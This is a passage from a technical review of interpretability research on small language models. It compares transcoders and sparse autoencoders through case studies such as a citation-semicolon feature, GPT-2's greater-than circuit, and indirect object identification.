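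$$g_i \times A^h_{t,s} \times \left(u_i \cdot \left[\left(W_{OV}^h\right)^{\top} e_j\right]\right)$$

The activation and the attention weight depend on the text, while the connection is fixed. In an invented example, a surname feature with an activation of 5, an attention weight of 0.5 and a connection of 0.4 would contribute 5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

The third tool is the de-embedding, which applies the same idea to the vocabulary. If the matrix $W_E$ has the embedding of each vocabulary token as a column, then

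$$W_E^{\top} e_j$$

is a list with one score per token, which gives the direct effect of that token's embedding on feature $j$. For one feature in the layer-0 transcoder, the tokens with the highest scores were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". All of these are endings of European surnames, and Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish ones. (The label is a little narrow, since "oglu" is Turkish and "chenko" Ukrainian.)

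This is about as close as a transcoder feature comes to table lookup. It activates roughly when the current token is on a certain list, which a researcher can get from the weights. De-embeddings are most informative in layer 0, where the MLP receives the token's embedding plus the output of a single attention layer. For features in later layers, the researchers usually followed the fixed connections back to layer-0 features and de-embedded those.

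A search algorithm links these steps. Starting from one active feature, it computes the contributions of all earlier transcoder features, every head and source position, and the token embedding. It keeps the largest few, repeats the calculation from each, and merges the paths into a graph. Like recursive DFA, the algorithm holds the attention weights and normalization factors fixed. This method is still used, and McDougall and colleagues recommend the transcoders in their collection for the same kind of circuit analysis.

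### Tracing feature 355

Among the first 12,800 prompts in the dataset, 11 made the feature fire above a strength of 11. Dunefsky and colleagues began with prompt 5701, where it reached 11.91 at token 37. The search returned contributions from that token and from several earlier ones:

| Token | Transcoder feature | What the weights connect it to |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (current) | Layer 0, features 16632 and 9188 | Variants of the semicolon |
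| 37 (current) | Layer 6, feature 11831 | The same two semicolon features |
| 36 | Layer 0, feature 13196 | Years such as 1973 and 1966 |
| 35 | Layer 6, feature 21046 | One layer-0 feature for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames |
| 31 | Layer 0, feature 10109 | The opening bracket |

The contributions from token 37 did not pass through attention heads. Those from earlier tokens did, notably through head 7.7 from position 35 and head 5.6 from position 36. From this, the researchers inferred that the input contained a bracket, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon, in that order, which looks like a citation in an academic text.

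A second prompt gave similar results, with one of the same semicolon features at the current token, the same bracket feature a little earlier and a different year feature just before the semicolon. This time head 2.9 carried the year information. Head 5.6 instead drew on a token 36 places back, where one active feature had "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" among its top de-embeddings. Several heads can therefore supply evidence of a citation, and that evidence can vary between prompts.

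The researchers decided that the feature responds to semicolons in parenthetical citations, and then looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. These included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which was prompt 5701 itself, and "(Robinson et al., 1984; Starkstein et al., 1988)". They found no unrelated texts among them.

The researchers had decided that token 35 was probably part of a surname, but the revealed text suggests that it was the comma after "Poeck", since their trace places the bracket at position 31, "P" at 32, "ck" at 34 and the year at 36. If so, attention had already moved information about the name to the comma, where the layer-6 "surname" feature fired, and that information then moved again to the semicolon. The weights correctly indicated what kind of information drives the layer-6 feature but were misleading about the token on which it fires.

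The researchers noticed that many of the strongest examples had a comma before the year, although their search had never found a comma feature. They compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;" and got activations of 12.48 and 12.13, so the semicolon feature hardly depends on the comma. This fits the trace, since without a comma the heads can presumably get the surname information from the name itself.

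They then repeated the comparison with transcoders in place of all the earlier MLPs, and the activations fell to 4.86 and 4.91. The comma still made almost no difference, but the feature fired at only about 40% of its normal strength. Some of what drives it in the real model must be missing or distorted in the transcoder version, and the list of contributions leaves that part out. Errors like this add up over layers. When the researchers replaced all 12 MLPs of GPT-2 Small, the model's loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23.

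### Whether both conditions must hold

Feature 355 can naturally be read as a conjunction of two conditions, that the current token is a semicolon and that information from earlier positions indicates a citation. The attention heads supply the second condition, and the feature's threshold combines the two, just as the unit in the toy layer combined "bank" with "river".

The trace supports part of this reading. It shows that the semicolon and the context both raise the activation, but a feature can add two contributions without requiring both. Suppose each contributes 6.5 and the bias is −1. The feature fires at 12, and either contribution alone would give 5.5. If each instead contributes 12 and the bias is −12, the feature also fires at 12, but either contribution alone would give 0. An attribution method assigns half of the total to each source in both cases because it leaves out the bias,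 which determines whether the feature needs both contributions or only one.

Some simple experiments would settle the matter. A researcher could put a semicolon into an ordinary sentence, replace the semicolon in a citation with another token, or remove the heads' contribution and see whether the feature stops activating. Dunefsky and colleagues report none of these experiments for feature 355, and they varied only the comma in the text.

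The researchers' search of the dataset gives indirect evidence that a semicolon alone isn't enough for a strong response. The 12,800 prompts, at 128 tokens each, contain about 1.6 million tokens and surely far more than 11 semicolons, yet the feature's activation exceeded 11 in only 11 prompts. A semicolon alone may well be enough for a weak response, because the researchers also saw weaker activations on semicolons in ordinary parentheses. Even a strong response doesn't require a surname and a year before the semicolon. In one of the strongest examples, "Res. 15, 241–247; 1978)", the semicolon follows page numbers. So the feature seems to fire on semicolons, and more strongly when there is more evidence of a citation.

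Holding attention fixed creates a further complication. Head 7.7 forms its query from the residual stream at the semicolon, so the semicolon may be one reason the head attends to the surname at all. With another token in its place, the surname information might never arrive. The QK circuit would then compute part of the conjunction before the MLP, and the additive contributions would look exactly the same.

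### The other eight features

Another of the nine studies came closer to testing a conjunction. Feature 235 seemed to depend almost entirely on the current token, and the layer-0 features contributing to it had "caught", "captured" and "catch" as their top de-embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that it fires on past-tense synonyms of "to catch". The texts contained only forms of "caught", and the word was a participle in all the strongest examples, as in "He was caught". The researchers measured an activation of 19.97 on that phrase and 0.81 on "He caught the ball".

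The token "caught" is in both phrases, so the context clearly decides whether the feature fires strongly. Later analysis of the paths showed a modest contribution from "was" through head 1.0. But when transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, the two activations became 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had lost most of the distinction, so the feature looked more like a plain detector of "caught" than it does in the original model. One feature isn't enough to tell whether this happens often, but if it does, circuits built from transcoders will understate how much MLP features depend on context.

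In most of the nine studies, the researchers added a stricter rule. Layer-0 features mostly respond to single tokens, so anyone who knows which of them are active can reconstruct much of the hidden prompt. The stricter version therefore forbids the use of layer-0 activations and leaves only the fixed connections to layer 0. The results of all nine, as the researchers graded them, were as follows:

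| Feature | Hypothesis from the blind study | What the texts showed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1447 | The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
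| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A local context feature | Failure |
| 9030 | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

Five successes in nine is a fair result for people working without the text, although one success was correctly predicting that a feature makes little sense. Only feature 1447 is a pure token feature. Its largest contribution from the current token was 3.5, while the largest from context was 0.23. The citation, interview and "although" features each depend on both a particular token and its context.

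The method failed on feature 479, which depends heavily on attention. On every prompt the researchers tried, much of the feature's activation came from earlier tokens through many heads. Directions carried back through attention tended to be harder to interpret, and the researchers settled on a phrase that matched the strongest examples but missed many of the weaker ones. So the method works best on features that depend mainly on the current token, and a researcher who reports only the clean traces will make an MLP layer seem to depend more on the current token than it does.

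### Counting context-free features

Blind case studies can't establish how common each type of feature is. To estimate that, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, and 50 from an SAE they had trained on the same MLP's input. They shuffled the features and looked at the strongest examples for each without knowing which tool it came from. They also marked features as context-free if they seemed to fire on only one or two tokens, regardless of the surrounding text.

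| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Context-free, among the interpretable | 6 | 16 |

Only 15% of the interpretable transcoder features were context-free, compared with 42% for the SAE, so "token-local" is a poor description of the transcoder dictionary. With samples of this size the percentages are rough, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (a standard test on the two counts gives p ≈ 0.01). The two dictionaries were also well matched, with about 44 and 48 features active per token and almost the same effect on the model's loss.

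Both encoders read the same vector, so the difference must come from what each tool is trained to produce. The SAE has to reproduce the whole stream, including the identity of the current token, whether or not this MLP uses it. The transcoder gains nothing from representing information that doesn't affect the MLP's output. A plausible explanation is that the SAE uses many of its features for token information that only passes through to later layers, though nobody has tested this directly.

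At this site, then, the transcoder has fewer token features than the SAE. We would expect the reverse if transcoders had a built-in tendency to find token lookup, so this result is evidence against attributing the contrast between attention and MLP dictionaries to such a tendency. But the comparison doesn't include an attention-output SAE. An attention layer's output is a different vector from the residual stream, and an SAE may find a quite different proportion of token features there.

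The researchers also inspected, more informally, the first 30 live features of a layer-8 transcoder in GPT-2 Small. Five fired on a single token whatever the context, four fired on different forms of one verb, and one had no pattern they could recognise. The other 20 had more complex patterns. Even some features that fire on only one word do so only in certain uses. One responds to "general" in "general manager" but not in "five-star general", and another responds to "with" in "filled with joy" but not in "I ate with him yesterday". In a quick inspection, these features would look like token lookup, but they depend on a grammatical distinction that the current token can't supply.

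### Different tools on the same MLP

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoders or SAEs trained on the MLP's output represent the MLP better, using one layer each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They trained several of each with different sparsity penalties and plotted the model's loss against the number of active features. The transcoders matched or beat the SAEs in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs, so they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the MLP's output with its average raises the loss only slightly, so the curves have little room to differ.

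This advantage did not hold on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, where Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs with the same number of active features. They suggest that transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to modern architectures such as Gemma's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. Another possible reason is that the JumpReLU activation improves SAEs more than it improves transcoders.

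Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared three tools on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs, ordinary transcoders and a new variant, the skip transcoder, on 8 billion tokens each, more than a hundred times as many as in the 2024 comparison. Instead of penalizing activity, they used a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to the predicted output:

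$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}\left(W_1 x + b_1\right) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can model the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the sparse features only need to model the rest.

A language model wrote a description of each feature from example texts, and the interpretability score measured how well that description predicts where the feature fires. In the detection test, a model uses the description to pick out the texts on which the feature is active. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the feature fires, and in the simulation test it estimates the activation on each token. Ordinary transcoders scored higher than SAEs but raised the loss of the model under study more. Skip transcoders scored higher than SAEs and raised the loss less.

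These scores have limited value for comparing feature types. A description such as "the token 'All'" is easy to write and apply, so a dictionary could score well simply by having many token features. Another limitation is that the SAEs read the MLP's output, while the transcoders read its input. In the blind comparison on Pythia-410M, where both tools read the MLP's input, a human judged 41 of 50 features interpretable for one tool and 38 of 50 for the other, a small difference. Part of the transcoders' advantage in the later study may therefore come from reading the input. To check this, a researcher would need to run the automated scores on an SAE trained on the MLP's input as well.

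The skip path also changes what a dictionary leaves out, because every direction in the MLP's input can pass through $W_{\text{skip}}$ without activating any feature. If an MLP only passed on "river earlier" in proportion to its strength, an ordinary transcoder would need a feature for it, while a skip transcoder could handle it through the matrix. A skip transcoder should therefore have a larger share of features for thresholds and combinations than an ordinary transcoder trained on the same MLP. The context-free count is worth repeating on both kinds of transcoder.

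All these studies are limited because nobody knows the correct features of a real MLP. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) got around this by training a small language model whose MLP neurons can serve as the correct features. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active contribute on any token, so the MLP's output is a sum of 8 known directions. For the middle layer, the researchers trained an SAE on the MLP's output and a transcoder on its input and output, both with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. They then searched each dictionary for the direction closest to each neuron's true output direction.

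The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE's decoder, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder's normalized error in predicting the output was also 3.8 times lower. The ranking was the same at other sparsity levels and with two other variants of the training method. This is the clearest evidence that transcoders get closer to an MLP's own units than SAEs do, but the test is unusually favorable to the transcoder because this MLP is also a wide ReLU layer with a TopK rule. Even so, a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the typical match is far from exact. The correspondence could well be worse in ordinary MLPs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, doubt that it exists for transcoder features other than those that copy single neurons.

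The sparse model also lets us study MLP features without a learned dictionary. On a prompt about a hungry character called Jack who goes "looking for something to", Korznikov and colleagues found that 11 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the model gives to "eat". Some of these neurons, in layer 0, fire on the single tokens "for", "something" and "to". Others in layers 0 and 1 represent the character's hunger and the fact that he has a name, and those in layers 2 to 4 promote "eat" and related verbs. Another neuron in layer 2 fires on the moral at the end of a story, which can't be identified from any single token. The MLPs in this small model therefore contain both neurons that detect single tokens and neurons that depend heavily on context.

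## Comparing years: the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small

For one numerical task in GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues could compare their account of the computation with an independent one, which they could not do for the citation feature. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to continue with two digits, and it strongly prefers years after 37. A year earlier, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had worked out which heads, MLP layers and neurons produce this preference in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*.

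### Heads that report the year, MLPs that compare

Hanna and colleagues filled the template "The ... lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX" with 120 nouns for things that last, such as "siege" and "voyage". They left out years that GPT-2 reads as a single token. A start year such as 1737 therefore always consists of two tokens, "17" and "37", and the answer is always one token. They measured performance by the probability difference, where $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit answer $y$:

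$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

A model that assigned 85% probability to later years, 5% to the start year or earlier ones, and 10% to other tokens would score 80%. GPT-2 Small scored 81.7% on average over 10,000 prompts. Its probabilities drop about 15 to 20 years after the start year, presumably because few of the wars and voyages in its training text lasted longer.

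The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible. They ran the model on a second version of each prompt, in which the start year ended in 01, and sent its signal along one route at a time. A component that normally makes years after 37 more likely then does the same for years after 1, and the score falls. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the answer. MLP 9 relied on head 9.1 for the start year, and MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The model scored 72.7% when only the routes in this circuit carried the true start year, and −36.6% when only the rest of the model carried it.

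The researchers then multiplied each component's output by the unembedding to see which tokens' logits it raises. The attention heads raise the start year's logit more than any other token's. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after it, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 of these years. MLP 8 affects the output mostly through the later MLPs. So in this circuit, attention supplies the start year, "37", and the MLPs turn it into "38 or later".

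Experiments show that the MLPs perform most of the comparison in GPT-2 Small, but the architecture doesn't require this. The comparison depends on only one moved token, unlike the "river" and "bank" example, which needed two conditions. A head that attends to "37" could in principle raise all the later years directly, since its OV circuit can map a source token to many different output patterns. Head 9.1 is also the leading head for the succession features in Kissane and colleagues' survey, which promote 17 after 15 and 16, so attention features can evidently favour a number other than the ones they read.

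Two of the six heads that feed MLP 8 are 5.1 and 5.5, the pair of induction heads from the same survey. The prompt suits induction because the second "17" repeats the first, which was followed by "37". Plain induction would predict "37" again, and the heads' outputs favour that token. The MLPs may therefore be correcting this prediction, which would be wrong here. If so, the wording should matter for head 5.1, which mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row have matched. Hanna's template repeats "the year 17", while "from 1737 to 17" repeats only "17".

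### Why no single unit computes greater-than

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and replacing the signal from most of them has almost no effect on the score. Hanna and colleagues examined the few that do affect it. One always pushes the output towards late years. Another lowers the logits of all years, but only when the start year is among the last ten or so. No single neuron could compute greater-than alone, because the correct years change with every start year and each neuron writes in one fixed direction. A stronger activation scales the neuron's effect on the answers without changing which years it promotes. The summed effect of the ten most important neurons gives a rough greater-than pattern, and summing the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

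A transcoder feature also writes in one fixed direction, so no single feature can mean "later than the start year" for every start year. The transcoder has to build the comparison from several features that each handle part of the range.

Suppose three features switch on when the start year reaches 20, 40 and 60, and each adds 1 to the score of every answer above its switching point. With a start year of 47, the first two are active. The answer 10 then scores 0, 30 scores 1, and 45, 50 and 70 score 2. Most of the wrong answers score lower than the correct ones, but 45 ties with 50. A fourth feature that switched on at 46 would separate them. A sharp cutoff for every start year therefore takes many features, even though each follows a simple rule.

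### The transcoder account

Dunefsky and colleagues used their transcoders to study the task on 100 prompts. At the position of the start year, features in the layer-0 transcoder respond to two-digit numbers. Head 9.1 moves their contributions to the last position, where they activate features in the layer-10 transcoder. This path agrees with the earlier work of Hanna and colleagues, who found by patching that the information the heads move comes mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0.

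To find out what the layer-10 features do, Dunefsky and colleagues measured two things about each feature for every two-digit year. The de-embedding score uses only the weights to estimate how strongly that year would activate the feature if it were the start year. The direct effect on the output shows how much the feature raises that year as an answer. When both are plotted by year, the important features have high de-embedding scores over a range of start years and raise the years that come later. This is the same pattern as in the toy example, although the curves are less tidy.

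The neuron analysis had given similar results using activations on prompts. The transcoder analysis also describes the feature's inputs using the weights alone, although this description leaves out the feature's bias and how strongly the head attends to the year.

These features don't fit neatly into either type we would expect from an MLP. They resemble token lookup, but they look up "37", which attention has moved, instead of the current token, "17". They could also be conjunctions if they require the text to describe a span of time. Some of Hanna and colleagues' other prompts suggest that any such requirement is loose. The same circuit recovered 88.9% of the behaviour on prompts about the price range of luxury goods. It was also active on "The war ended in the year 1737 and started in the year 17", where the model predicted later years even though the right answer is an earlier one.

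### Keeping only a few units

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how concentrated layer 10's computation is in its transcoder features and in its neurons. They kept only the most important transcoder features, set the others to zero, and measured the probability difference, then did the same with the neurons. With fewer than 24 units kept, the transcoder features recovered more of the behaviour than the neurons did.

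This is good evidence that the transcoder gives a shorter description of the task, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The transcoder has eight times as many features as the layer has neurons, so it is more likely to contain a few that suit any given task. Its sparsity penalty also encourages it to concentrate the layer's work in few features, while nothing in GPT-2's training encourages the neurons to do the same. The result is therefore better evidence of which units are convenient for a researcher than of which ones the model actually uses.

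Keeping more features doesn't always raise the score. Adding feature 5315 of the layer-10 transcoder, or tc10[5315], to the other kept features lowers it. Given how the metric is defined, even a feature that is strongly active on the task can lower the score, by shifting probability from later years to the start year, earlier years, or tokens that aren't years.

A transcoder might contain a feature like this for at least two reasons. The feature could be an error in the transcoder's approximation of the MLP, or it could represent something the model really does that doesn't raise the score. GPT-2 gives more probability to end years soon after the start year, so some part of it has to lower the probability of distant ones, and a feature that does so can lower the total probability of later years. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could subtract the feature's contribution from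 the output of the original MLP. If the score rose there too, the feature would correspond to a real suppressing effect in the model. Measuring the feature's effect within a small set of kept features isn't enough, because other features that normally balance it may be missing.

### What an attention dictionary might show

Dunefsky and colleagues held the attention pattern fixed and used no attention-output SAE, so their account begins after head 9.1 has attended to the start year. Attention to the start year varies with the year and is rather low for 01. In Hanna and colleagues' patching experiments, giving the heads the wrong queries and keys reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, while giving them the wrong values destroyed it. These results suggest that, for this task, fixing the attention pattern leaves out a modest part of the mechanism and that the information the heads move is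 the larger part.

An attention-output SAE at layer 9 should have features that represent the start year and fire on the second "17". DFA should trace them to head 9.1 and to the position of "37". Each feature may cover a range of years rather than a single one. Hanna and colleagues found that the start years lie in order along a curve in the output of another head in the circuit, 7.10, and a dictionary could cover such a curve with overlapping features. A feature for "start year in the thirties" would then fire on mostly the same prompts as one of the layer-10 transcoder features.

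The two features should differ in their direct effects. If attention only supplies the year, the layer-9 feature should raise the thirties, while the transcoder feature should raise later years. Succession complicates this, since head 9.1 might also raise the next number. If layer-9 features raised all the later years, attention would be doing part of the comparison, and this case would be weaker evidence for the contrast between attention and MLP layers.

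O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, did train a sparse autoencoder on attention-head outputs for this task, but their purpose was to identify which heads belong to a circuit. They used outputs from all the heads of GPT-2 Small on ten prompts, five ordinary and five with an impossible ending, such as "from 2024 to 19". Their dictionary had only 200 features. For each head, they kept the strongest feature and counted how many features appeared only on the ordinary prompts. A head with many of these was likely to belong to the circuit.

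The model performed nearly as well with only the selected heads intact. When all the other heads received activations from corrupted prompts, its probability difference was 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for the intact model. However, O'Neill and Bui averaged each head's output over all positions before training, so the features can't show what arrives at the final "17". They also acknowledge that the features may be hard to interpret. Testing the prediction about layer 9 requires a dictionary trained on ordinary text, with separate activations for each position.

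Kissane and colleagues' layer-9 SAE is of this kind, but it might not be accurate enough. On another GPT-2 task, naming the right person, they judged that their SAEs for the later layers were probably insufficient. They expected features for individual names to be numerous but rare in the training text, which makes them hard to learn, and features for individual years could have the same problem. Linear directions also may not capture everything the MLPs use. When Hanna and colleagues erased the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

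### A cross-layer transcoder on the same task

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, also analyzes this task in GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several MLP layers, with 49,152 features per layer. They built an attribution graph, a map of the active features and their effects on one another, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers, then varied the start year to see how each feature behaved.

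| Feature | Start years on which it acts | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Raises years above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Raises about 10 to 30, lowers later years |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Raises years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Raises low years, lowers high ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Raises years ending in 2 |

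The first two rows broadly agree with the earlier accounts, since each feature raises a block of larger numbers and no single feature handles every start year. In ordinary text, features in this group tend to fire just before the larger numbers in a sequence, and some also do this for prices and percentages. But Goodfire found that several of the most influential features depend less on the start year than Hanna's neurons do, while others act on a much narrower range. Feature 349410 seems more like a lookup for one special case than part of a general comparison. The neuron analysis also has no clear counterpart to the features for even numbers, numbers ending in 2 or multiples of 5.

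Some of these differences probably come from the choice of prompt. After 1711, 88 of the 100 two-digit answers are correct, so a feature that favours large numbers will help without comparing the years. A start year ending in 60 would have been a harder test. Goodfire acknowledges that selecting features on a single prompt may have included distractors, and that averaging over many prompts might give a circuit closer to Hanna's.

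Feature 402486 favours small numbers, so Goodfire describes it as seemingly incorrect for the task. But after a start year of 11, small numbers include 12 to 26, the most likely end years for a war. The feature may therefore help the model predict a plausible length, even though it works against a preference for all later years. The same could be true of tc10[5315], though nobody has compared the two features.

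Interpreting the parity feature requires more caution. In ordinary text, the feature fires most strongly just before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general representation of opposition that also covers odd and even numbers. This interpretation rests on a set of top examples and a chart of one prompt template, and Goodfire reports that these two kinds of evidence conflict for many of its features. For instance, the chart for feature 349410 shows an effect only for the start year 11, while the examples from ordinary text include many other numbers.

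The cross-layer transcoder also places some of the computation earlier in the model. Feature 425104, the strongest influence on the answer 18, reads the input of MLP 8. Head 9.1 comes later, so any information the feature has about the start year must arrive through earlier heads. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 8 doesn't directly raise the later years as MLPs 9 and 10 do. The two findings are compatible because a layer-8 feature in this kind of transcoder can also write to the outputs of MLPs 9, 10 and 11. The layer where such a feature reads is therefore weak evidence of where the original model compares the years.

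## Finding the indirect object: both dictionaries in one model

For the year-comparison task, researchers had transcoder features but no matching attention features. Researchers have used both to study a different task in GPT-2 Small, called indirect object identification, in which the model has to name who receives something rather than who gives it. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary".

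### The account in terms of heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour through the model's attention heads. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the model on the same task, presumably because the right name there must have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

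The main steps of the head-level account are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both write into the residual stream that this name is a repeat.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and copy this information.
3. Name mover heads use the copied information in their queries. It steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

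The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all other heads with averages from prompts containing three different names, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They also used their account of the circuit to construct prompts that should confuse the model. In these prompts, an extra sentence repeats "Mary" too, so the model can no longer find the answer by checking which name is repeated. The model preferred "John" in 23% of them, up from 0.7%.

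One part of the account remained unclear. The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name is the repeat (a token signal) and something about where it first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, and found that a simple sum predicts the result well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

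Here $P$ is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it points to the other name. $T$ is 1 for the original token signal, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated name. With the right name but the wrong position, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. Both values are negative, meaning the model prefers "John", so position outweighs the name itself.

Adding text before the sentence barely changed the result (3.57 against 3.56), which rules out absolute position as the signal. The researchers expected the signal to be the distance between the two occurrences of "John" but left the question open.

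### Before or after "and"

Kissane and colleagues looked for the position signal with their attention-output SAE for layer 5, which contains two induction heads. They removed the SAE's features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features fired there at least once across 100 prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed.

Which of these three features matter depends on the order of the names. Two matter in "John and Mary" prompts and fire on a repeated token that previously came before "and". The third matters in "Mary and John" prompts and fires on one that previously came after "and". The same three stood out when the researchers removed features only from what the S-inhibition heads copy. So the position signal seemed to be whether the name came before or after "and".

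In *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (2024), a forum post on the same work, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues add that all three features come mainly from one induction head, 5.5. The head's attention pattern looks like ordinary induction for both name orders, so a researcher studying only the head could hardly tell the features apart.

To test the hypothesis without the SAE, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from altered prompts. The first set of altered prompts had different names, filler text at the start and more filler between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting both layers' outputs to zero. The second set changed only "and" to "alongside",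 which preserved 43%.

Changing the distance did little harm, which is good evidence against the distance hypothesis. The results also count against a more general signal such as "this was the first name", which would survive the change to "alongside". But the researchers' claim that the signal depends *solely* on "and" is a little too strong, because other substitutes preserved between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"). Perhaps the features respond weakly to other ways of joining two names.

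The SAE also helped explain how the signal affects later attention. Kissane and colleagues traced one route from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover head 9.9. They split the query side into attention features and the key side into features of the residual stream, then calculated how much each query-key pair contributes to the attention score for the second name. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance over 100 prompts, while all pairs involving reconstruction errors explained about 15%.

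These pairs lower attention to the name after "and" when it is "John" (in "Mary and John" prompts) and raise it when it is "Mary" (in "John and Mary" prompts). The S-inhibition head therefore sometimes promotes the right answer directly, in addition to inhibiting the wrong one. This analysis goes further than DFA, which takes the attention pattern as given.

The researchers could not follow the whole circuit this way. Only their SAEs for layers 1 to 6 preserved the model's performance on the task. MLPs also limited how far they could trace. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* gives the example "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", after which the model predicts "he". They traced part of this prediction back to a feature that fires after names. Most of that feature's activation came from the MLP in layer 5, where the trace had to end. A smaller contribution came from a layer-2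 attention feature for the token after "Dave".

### A graph with both kinds of feature

At about the same time, Ge, Zhu and colleagues combined the two tools in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They trained an SAE on every attention layer's output in GPT-2 Small and a transcoder on every MLP, starting with 24,576 features in each. Unlike Kissane's group, they took the attention output after the output matrix, so their attention features write directly into the residual stream.

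With transcoders in place of the MLPs and the attention weights held fixed, every feature's activation follows from earlier activations:

$$a_u = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_v k_{v,u}\, a_v\right)$$

The weight $k_{v,u}$ measures how strongly feature $v$ drives feature $u$. It equals the fixed connection that Dunefsky and colleagues used for the citation feature, multiplied by the attention weight if an attention head moves the information. On a given prompt, the contributions to an active feature add up exactly. Ge and colleagues call the result a linear computation graph.

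The sums are exact only for the version of the model with transcoders. The formula also omits the encoder biases, so, as with the citation feature, the graph can't show whether a feature needs all of its inputs.

A complete graph would be unreadable. The L0 values that Ge and colleagues report add up to about 990 active attention features and 860 active transcoder features per token across all layers. The attention figure is about five times that of Kissane's SAEs. Ge and colleagues therefore work backwards from a chosen output and drop each feature whose contribution falls below a threshold before assigning any credit to that feature's own inputs.

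Suppose the logit for "Mary" gets 5 from feature A and 0.2 from feature B, and an earlier feature supplies 3 of A's contribution and all of B's. Ordinary attribution credits the earlier feature with 3.2. Applying a threshold of 0.5 first removes B, so the earlier feature gets only 3, with no credit for its effect through a feature that won't appear in the final graph. On 20 indirect-object prompts, applying the threshold first recovered more of the logit than ordinary attribution did with the same number of features.

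Ge and colleagues see a further advantage in leaving the model intact. Removing components can be misleading on this task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Attribution on an intact run avoids this problem, but unlike an intervention, it doesn't test whether the real model changes as the graph predicts.

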